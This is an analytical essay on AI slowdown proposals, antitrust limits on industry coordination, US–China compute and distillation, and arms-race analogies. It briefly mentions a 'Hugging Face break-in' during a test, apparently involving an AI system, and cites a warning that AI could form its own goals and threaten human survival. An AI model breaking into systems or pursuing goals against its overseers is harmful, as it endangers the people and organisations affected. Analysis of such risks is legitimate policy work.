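Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been talking for weeks about working together on safety, and were planning a body to set industry standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

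Musk and Altman had founded a company largely because they distrusted Hassabis. Their willingness to accept common limits with him fits the claim that they were racing out of fear of one another. But they endorsed only a general idea, and none of them had yet accepted a specific limit that would hurt. Amodei himself presented the plan as nearly painless, since a joint slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and almost anyone would accept such an offer, whatever their motive.

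### What competition law allows

American antitrust law makes the second step risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead explains that a joint pause has this form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

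A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did weigh the reasons for an agreement. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument a frontal assault on the law's basic policy. AI companies could argue that their case differs because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people who are not their customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to that argument, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation first.

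He uses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on the details. Companies would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other companies, which would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. If each company decided for itself whether to stop, there would be little legal risk. If each signed a contract with the same auditor, the risk would be greater but perhaps defensible. If they signed a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it automatically. Firm commitments, checks and penalties help make such a scheme work, but they are also the best proof that the companies have made an illegal agreement. A law requiring companies to stop would largely solve this problem, because they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

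Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and do not need to, because an agreement can be illegal even if the concerns behind it are sincere.

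Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle, but only to agreements between companies. A company may still slow down by itself or ask Congress to make every company slow down, so antitrust law doesn't explain why a company would do neither.

### A delay of six weeks

Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leaders are often only months apart.

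The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that this estimate is probably slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic postponed one large training run but continued its other research, which makes up most of the work that leads to better models.

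Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help with AI research. Lifland thinks this matters more. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it as progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach similar results for superintelligence, but they use the AI Futures Project's model, so their results do not independently confirm his. They point out that all these delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for safety work.

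These forecasts are very uncertain, and the AI Futures Project wants a far longer slowdown than Amodei does. But if the estimate of two or three days is even roughly right, Anthropic gave up very little ground in the race for capabilities. It may lose more in sales if its next product comes out later. A company afraid of its rivals would give up only a little, but so would one that wanted to look responsible without sacrificing much.

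### The case against taking the companies at their word

An article in The American Conservative argues that the companies are forming a cartel. In its account, they spend enormous sums because each has to keep up with the others, and a joint slowdown would let them all spend less without a more aggressive competitor overtaking them. Costly regulations would keep newcomers out, and coordination with China would restrain the makers of cheap models that anyone can download. The article compares the plan to American railways' past lobbying for published rates, which stopped any railway from secretly undercutting the rest. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could similarly show each company whether the others were keeping to the deal.

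People with very different politics support the cartel argument. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". PYMNTS reports in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether an exemption would strengthen the biggest firms.

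The incentive exists whether or not the companies are sincere, so it is a good reason to keep any waiver narrow. But if the companies spend so much because they fear being overtaken, as the cartel theory assumes, then rivalry does drive the pace. There is also little sign yet of the savings a cartel would bring. The biggest companies had still not cut their spending plans in October, a month after Amodei's essay, though such plans take time to change. And in its February policy, Anthropic recommended sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which would be odd if it wanted to use regulation against them.

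Others suspect that Amodei wanted publicity before Anthropic's share sale. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. The September essay came about two months before the sale, which raised $81 billion on 19 November, a record for a first sale of shares. The six-week delay came eleven days after the sale, too late to help promote it. A sceptic could reply that this timing also spared Anthropic from giving buyers unwelcome news. OpenAI, by contrast, postponed its share sale and cited its safety work. The American Conservative suspects that OpenAI's growing losses were part of the reason, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

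Karpf mainly objects that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have government power behind them. Without it, evaluators would depend on the company's goodwill, and if they earned a fraction of what its engineers earn, many would end up applying for jobs there. He thinks the arrangement would be more like the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its fraud.

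Amodei partly answered this in his November essay, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as Mowshowitz quotes him. He asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for a government power to block companies from training models as well as releasing them. He also opposed weakening companies' legal liability for harm, and wanted states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress. A power to stop Anthropic's own training would probably not give it an advantage, unless it expected regulators to be harder on others. But supporting a law puts no burden on a company until the law passes, and Mowshowitz, who supports much of the plan, finds that the evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their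 trade secrets.

Much of this conduct fits fear of rivals and the desire for gain equally well. Either could lead a company to support common limits or chip controls, or to delay one training run by six weeks. OpenAI's pause is harder to explain by gain alone, and so is Amodei's request for a power that governments could use against his own company. The lobbying against chip controls is harder to explain by fear. A company with a long and obvious lead would be a better test, because it could slow down without losing its place. Google in 2017 is the closest example, but few people then thought its systems were dangerous.

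## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

American companies that cite China as their reason to hurry assume that China is hurrying too. The Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI, but none of its main plans makes superintelligence a goal. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious, and the head of Alibaba has called superintelligence the ultimate aim. People who think the race is real and people who call it a fiction disagree mostly about how much these companies' ambitions reveal about the government's, and how long the government will keep its current priorities.

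### The government's plans

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the AI plan that first alarmed Washington (translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, in *Full Translation*). The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted a first-mover advantage. It set targets for 2020 and 2025, and China was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. So the government declared a race for leadership in science, industry and defence, but its goals for 2030 contain nothing about machines smarter than people.

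In its AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the State Council (2025) concentrated on getting people to use AI. It wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It also tells officials to promote AI in crop breeding, elder care, public tendering and many other areas. Transformer points out that the initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The State Council does ask for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, which would help a country run ordinary services as well as build AGI.

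China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026 and running to 2030, is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). The mention is part of one sentence, where the planners encourage the exploration of pathways towards general AI alongside work on agents and robots. They write about chips much more urgently, demanding unconventional measures and decisive breakthroughs. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the writer Johanna Costigan notes that the government's annual work report for 2026 omits AGI, and concludes that Beijing sees it as worth pursuing over the longer term but not as pressing. In the same forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa stresses how much AI in general has risen on the agenda, with 52 mentions in the plan compared with six in the previous one. He also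 finds the language of competition strikingly similar to the Trump administration's.

Even the half-sentence may mean less than it seems to in English, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, also translates as "general-purpose AI", which could describe any system that handles many kinds of task. Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued over this in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*. One pointed out that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017, and another replied that a five-year plan matters more because officials' promotions usually depend on it.

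### What Chinese companies want

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Wu described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would add to that. Amazon alone expects to spend about four times Alibaba's original commitment in 2026. Both companies' budgets also pay for data centres that rent out ordinary computing.

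Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has a more specific plan. In July 2026 its co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, Mint reported. He called the effort the "Touch High Project" and also promised billions of dollars for safety, including research into how AI systems reach their decisions. In September Zhipu said it would put about 60% of a $5 billion fundraising round into its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. Anthropic has raised many times the size of that round in total.

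That same month, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions published a five-stage road map for self-improving AI. At the first stage, an AI system carries out improvements that engineers designed, and at the last, it keeps refining its own methods of improvement. The researchers gave no timetable. Work on self-improvement does not prove that a company wants superintelligence, since the researchers also expect it to save labour and computing costs. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu is an obvious exception, at least in what he says.

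### The case that Americans have imagined the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI." They found that most of the government's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought present methods probably could not produce it. China's leaders wanted AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state investment resembling the Manhattan Project, and concluded that American companies were racing one another and using China as a justification.

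Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Officials who think of AI this way have less reason to fear coming second. Sheehan warns that American policymakers who assume a race to AGI will have an increasingly unrealistic picture of what China is doing.

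Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agrees that China is competing, but for goals other than superintelligence. In *China is running multiple AI races*, he describes companies trying to get more out of scarce chips, spread their free models around the world, and put AI into cars, phones and robots. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal was not to achieve AGI.

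His best evidence is China's response when the United States relaxed export controls on the H200, one of Nvidia's advanced chips. Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would surely have bought every chip it could get. The choice makes much more sense if Beijing expects a long contest in which it cannot rely on American suppliers.

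These critics are not wholly independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, which also quotes Sheehan and Chan. The critics made most of their case before Zhipu announced its project in the summer of 2026. They remain persuasive about the government's plans, but the claim that Chinese companies are not trying to build AGI is now hard to defend.

### Following fast

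If Beijing is not trying to reach superintelligence first, it still needs a way to compete with a country that has more computing power. Some observers call its strategy "fast follow". As Astral Codex Ten describes it, China is working to match American chip production, which it expects to take about ten years. In the meantime, it accepts somewhat worse models, keeps the gap small by smuggling chips and copying or stealing American advances, and tries to win by using AI more widely. China could still come out ahead if its slightly older models run factories, robots and drones while American models, which might be cleverer, only answer questions from data centres.

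The AI+ targets fit this strategy well. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Chinese officials care most about widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer, which also fits the strategy.

Astral Codex Ten infers that China's leaders do not really believe in superintelligence. If they did, they could not be so relaxed about lagging, because a rival that built it first would make their lead in drones and humanoid robots irrelevant. But they may have had little choice about lagging. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less money, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to rely entirely on scale. A country that badly wanted superintelligence but lacked the chips and money for the American approach might also concentrate on efficiency and applications. Beijing's limit on chip imports counts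 against that explanation, because it made the country's shortage worse.

The strategy may also be going out of date. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China’s hard-tech rise core to his policy*, argues that China, once a fast follower, has now reached the frontier in some technologies, partly because of American pressure.

### The case that Beijing is racing, or soon will be

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that the Chinese government wants both AGI and everyday applications, and that observers are wrong to contrast the two. In its view, applications bring growth and political support, while frontier research gives China control of the technology. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, to seize the opportunity and win the advantage in AI. The city of Beijing and the science ministry backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and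 Shanghai started a general AI programme in 2025.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Jamestown counts competitions in Anhui and Inner Mongolia for applications of "general AI", where the term may well mean general-purpose software. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute, is not following the American route. He doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Jamestown also treats the AI+ targets for smart devices and agents as targets for "applied AGI", which goes well beyond what the State Council wrote. But Jamestown's main argument still holds. A government can promote AI in factories and pursue AGI at the same time, so Beijing's attention to factories does not prove that it has no interest in AGI.

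Beijing could also have a secret programme, and nobody outside the government can rule this out. But present methods need enormous numbers of chips, which China lacks, and Transformer reports no concerted state effort to pool the country's computing power. Such an effort would be hard, though not impossible, to hide.

China seems more likely to change its mind about racing to build superintelligence than to be hiding a programme to do so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would come to recognise the importance of AGI. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, a system that can find security flaws in software by itself. According to Mint, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Zhipu said in August that it had matched Mythos.

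In November, jacquesthibs reports, the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Officials who take that possibility seriously might try to prevent it or try to build such AI first, and the journal did not call for slowing down. In late 2026, China's government was competing hard in AI but had not visibly committed to building superintelligence. It could do so quickly if it believed the United States was about to succeed.

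### Two rivals that Americans misjudged

The United States has at least twice built weapons out of fear of a rival that turned out to be far behind. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The Americans began the Manhattan Project in earnest in 1942, the year German officials decided a bomb would come too late to affect the war. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the Americans carried on, testing their first bomb in July and dropping two on Japan in August.

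Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. In a 1985 essay, he recalled asking his colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, while others hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan. The project thus outlasted the fear of Germany that had started it. Likewise, if American fears about China turned out to be mistaken, AI companies would still have investors to repay and researchers curious to see what they could build.

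The Manhattan Project also helped to create a real competitor. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Stalin, whose spies had also been reporting on the Allied work, approved a small programme. He made it a top priority only after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. People who expect Beijing to change course once AI's power is clear can cite this as a strong precedent.

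The fear of a "missile gap" was wrong from the beginning. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably lower. The United States was ahead, yet Kennedy's administration settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

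Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, explained the decision in a 1967 speech. He had seen no evidence that the Soviet Union planned a large build-up, but it had the industry for one, so he had expanded the American missile force as a precaution. The United States ended up with more missiles than it needed, and McNamara acknowledged that the Soviet Union was now building more partly in response. By about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Soviet leaders had other reasons too, including their humiliation over Cuba in 1962, so the American build-up doesn't fully explain theirs. But fear kept the American build-up going even after the evidence for a missile gap had collapsed, because officials had come to fear what the Soviet Union could do. An American official who accepts that China has no superintelligence programme can reason the same way, since China could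 always start one.

A mistaken belief can come true in this way because the rival sees the preparations but has to guess the intentions behind them. American chip controls may already be having this effect. Liu argues that they have strengthened Xi's determination to make China self-sufficient. Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting* gives earlier examples: China developed its own nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union withdrew its experts, and its own space station after American law shut it out of the international one.

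Fear on one side can also weaken advocates of caution on the other. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, Transformer reports.

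## If the United States slowed down, would China overtake it?

Even without a government plan for superintelligence, Chinese companies could overtake American ones by improving their models while the Americans waited. Amodei wrote, in a passage that Qian quotes, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than the American lead. He assumes that those projects would keep up their present speed, but they would probably slow down too, because they get much of their progress from American work. A moderate American slowdown would therefore reduce the lead by less than Amodei's reasoning suggests, and longer delays before release might not reduce it at all. If the United States stopped completely and China did not, China would eventually overtake it.

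### How large the lead is

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. Nearly all the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the best open-weight model trailed. On 3 December that model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on a broad index of tests 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published its model on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. The measured lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so the result depends a good deal on the date of measurement. Both figures are longer than Anthropic's six-week training delay.

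The research group Epoch AI evens out these swings. For each day since 2023, it calculated how long it had been since the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. Epoch's data stop around the start of 2026, and the gap may have narrowed since. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

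The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. A company can prepare its model for a public test, so the secret ones are probably a better guide. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz suspected that Moonshot's previous model also did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

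All these estimates use public release dates. American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. In December 2026, an analysis in ChinaTalk added two months to account for this difference, which would raise Epoch's average from seven months to nine.

Headlines about China's progress have changed more than the measurements have. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that China could close the gap quickly even if American companies pulled ahead again. But Mowshowitz noted that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

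### How the follower gains from the leader

The American lead of six or seven months is small given how much more compute the United States has. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with compute in the past, it calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.

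Drafting probably explains most of the difference. The word comes from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader faces less wind and can keep up with less effort. In AI, the main form of drafting is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

An American company has no better model to learn from, so it teaches its model a skill such as repairing software through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task repeatedly and gets a reward when it succeeds. American companies now spend more than half their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Once the American company sells access to the finished model, a Chinese company opens accounts, sometimes through resellers, gives the model many tasks and records its answers. It trains its own model to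 imitate them and gets much of the skill without paying for the trial and error. It can then add its own reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek showed how well this works by distilling its own most powerful model into a small one. Training on 800,000 examples raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Distilling American models takes far more data. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. By September 2026, Anthropic had counted over 180 million messages from five companies in five months.

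A follower also saves money by waiting. American companies pay high prices for new training data and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell to others much more cheaply months later. Research ideas spread through publications and gossip, and spies may steal them.

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3¼ months, and 6.5 months is two doublings, or a factor of four. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more, because the Institute counted only distillation.

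The evidence behind the 6.5 months is thin, though. The Institute based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's published experiments, and if Chinese engineers are better at saving compute than it assumed, it has wrongly attributed some of their gains to distillation. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), guesses that distillation can shrink a compute gap by a factor of several but probably can't make up for a tenfold one. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the copying Anthropic reported early in 2026 had a very mixed effect, and that DeepSeek's share of it was quite small. Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to its design.

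Events since the summer of 2026 suggest that following American labs does help Chinese ones keep up. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his staff in July that they would no longer distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that this was making ByteDance fall behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made distillation harder, partly by hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. Zhipu then missed its November date for its next flagship model, and a person familiar with the matter blamed the safeguards in part, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect the same month and could delay the model further, which makes it harder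 to isolate the effect of the safeguards. ByteDance's case is better evidence because it gave up distillation by choice.

### Limits on compute and on AI-driven research

The American government could slow AI development by limiting its companies' compute. The American lead would shrink by much less than the compute did, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. The table applies the Institute's figures to tighter and tighter limits, assuming that China's compute stays the same and that drafting always closes half the gap.

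| Compute that American companies keep | Advantage over Chinese companies | Lead without drafting | Lead with drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | about 10 months | about 5 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | about 3 months |
| A sixteenth | none | none | none |

These numbers extrapolate a long way from a rule of thumb. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, while the Institute's figures imply about 11 months. Nobody knows China's total compute precisely, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claimed accuracy only to within a factor of ten. But the general pattern does not depend on exact figures. American companies could probably give up half their compute and still lead, and Chinese companies would slow down too because they would have fewer American advances to copy. ChinaTalk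 similarly concludes that such limits would erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

The result would change if Chinese compute grew quickly while American compute stood still. The Institute expected China's supply to rise from the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. If American compute stayed fixed, that growth would cut the 13-month lead by about three months in a little over a year. The forecast predates the new rule on rented chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents a third of the compute it can use for its most advanced models, so the rule could slow the growth considerably if officials enforce it.

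A government could also restrict the use of AI to do AI research. This puts the lead at greater risk, because research that speeds up further research has compounding effects. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and forbids automated research, and Chinese companies then use it to double their speed. They would gain a month every month and catch up in nine. They would need models good enough to automate research and enough compute to run many copies of them, and they are behind on both. The restriction is fairly safe while Chinese companies can't automate much of their research, but the United States could lose its lead once they can.

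### Longer delays before release

Another policy would let companies keep building models but require them to test each one for longer before releasing it. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company matches it in October. The real lead is nine months, although the public sees only seven. Now suppose a law delays the release by six months, to September. If the Chinese company relies on copying the released model, its version could be delayed by as much as six months, to the following April. If it copies nothing, it still finishes in October, and the public sees a lead of one month. In both cases the American company still finishes in January, so its real lead does not shrink.

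ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the real lead and perhaps widen it. That would change if American companies lost so much revenue that they had to cut research, or if someone stole the finished models before release. ChinaTalk accepts that revenue would fall, but doubts that all the lost sales would go to Chinese companies.

A release delay also does much less for safety than pacing, because the company's most capable systems keep improving and it can still use them internally. A delay would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

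### If only the United States stopped

If the United States stopped completely, rather than just slowing down, and China carried on, Chinese companies could still copy the last American models. At their recent pace, they might draw level within a year. They would probably slow down after that, with nobody left to follow, but they would still advance and so overtake the American companies.

Some people in China doubt that companies used to copying could get much further on their own. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap with the leaders and would make it hard to surpass them. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it became more original. Both men want their companies to move beyond copying, and a long American halt would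 give them time to do it.

### What ordinary safety rules would cost

Most safety laws would slow American companies far less than any of these policies. In November 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of complying with laws like those of California and New York, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test their models for dangerous abilities. Two nonprofits that already did such tests had yearly budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company and expected the next big training run to cost $25–75 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for possible later requirements, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are.

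A country able to train a model ten times bigger than China's best could still train one about 9.8 times bigger after losing 2% of its compute. On the Institute for Progress's figures, that loss would set the country back about three days.

Alexander's estimate is a good answer to people who say that any safety law would let China win the race. But it does not cover Amodei's current proposal, a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model for research. A company can't make up for that delay by spending 2% more. Alexander also makes an exception for rules that burden the many schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI, because China hopes to win by using AI more widely.

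### What could erase the lead

Better Chinese chips would undermine most of these calculations, but for now China makes few good ones. It cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and ServerNews reports that Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. The chips also need fast memory. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has started producing a type that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

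Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that export controls have pushed China into building a chip industry that will make it a stronger competitor. His think tank has corporate supporters, which could bias his argument, but Huawei executives have also credited American policy with their progress. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to win an early race, but accepts that China will be in a strong position if AI does not begin to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s. A slowdown of a year or two is therefore much safer for the American lead than a ten-year one.

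China has other advantages, but they would matter less during a short slowdown. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run inefficient chips, but extra electricity can't replace the chips it lacks. It also trains many excellent researchers, but most of those who were working in the United States have stayed there. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research Qian cites.

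Researchers who stay in China might find a way to do far more with the same chips. DeepSeek has already invented important techniques for saving compute, and a chip shortage gives researchers a reason to look for others. Ho thinks companies with plenty of compute are more likely to make big discoveries, because testing an idea takes a lot of compute. He notes that many of the most notable advances have come from such companies, including Google and OpenAI. American companies can also copy what Chinese companies publish. Still, he does not rule out a Chinese breakthrough, and a company that made one could keep it secret.

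Theft could erase the lead overnight, because whoever stole a finished model would need only enough compute to run it, not to train it. RAND concluded that nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers, so this is a serious possibility. But the risk of theft is a poor reason to build faster, since without better security the new models could be stolen too. Anthropic intends to use its six-week delay to work on security, which would help protect whatever lead remains.

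The value of the lead also depends on how fast AI improves. Mowshowitz wrote in July that Chinese models were fewer months behind than before, but that "the months are denser now", with more progress in each. Ho expects companies with the most compute to gain most from automated research, which could widen the American lead. Being three months ahead instead of six and a half would matter little at an ordinary pace of progress, but it could matter enormously if automated research produced years of progress in a few months. An official who expected such rapid progress might reject even a slowdown that kept the United States ahead.

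## When does fear of a rival make racing rational?

An official who refuses to slow down because of China has to weigh how bad it would be to come second, how likely racing is to end in catastrophe, and what China would do if his own country raced or held back. Researchers have built formal models of this choice since at least 2013. In these models, racing makes sense for someone who fears defeat almost as much as extinction, or who is sure that the rival will race regardless and would beat anyone who held back. Rivals do better to hold back if they take the danger seriously and can trust each other.

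### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

People who call the AI race unstoppable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment from the 1950s that RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) retells. The police have caught two partners in crime, and each can betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. An AI race is a prisoner's dilemma if each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither race.

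*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a contest in which each country's score is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth, so a country that pauses alone loses ground to its rival. The score does not account for catastrophe, so the conclusion that everyone races follows almost directly from the assumptions.

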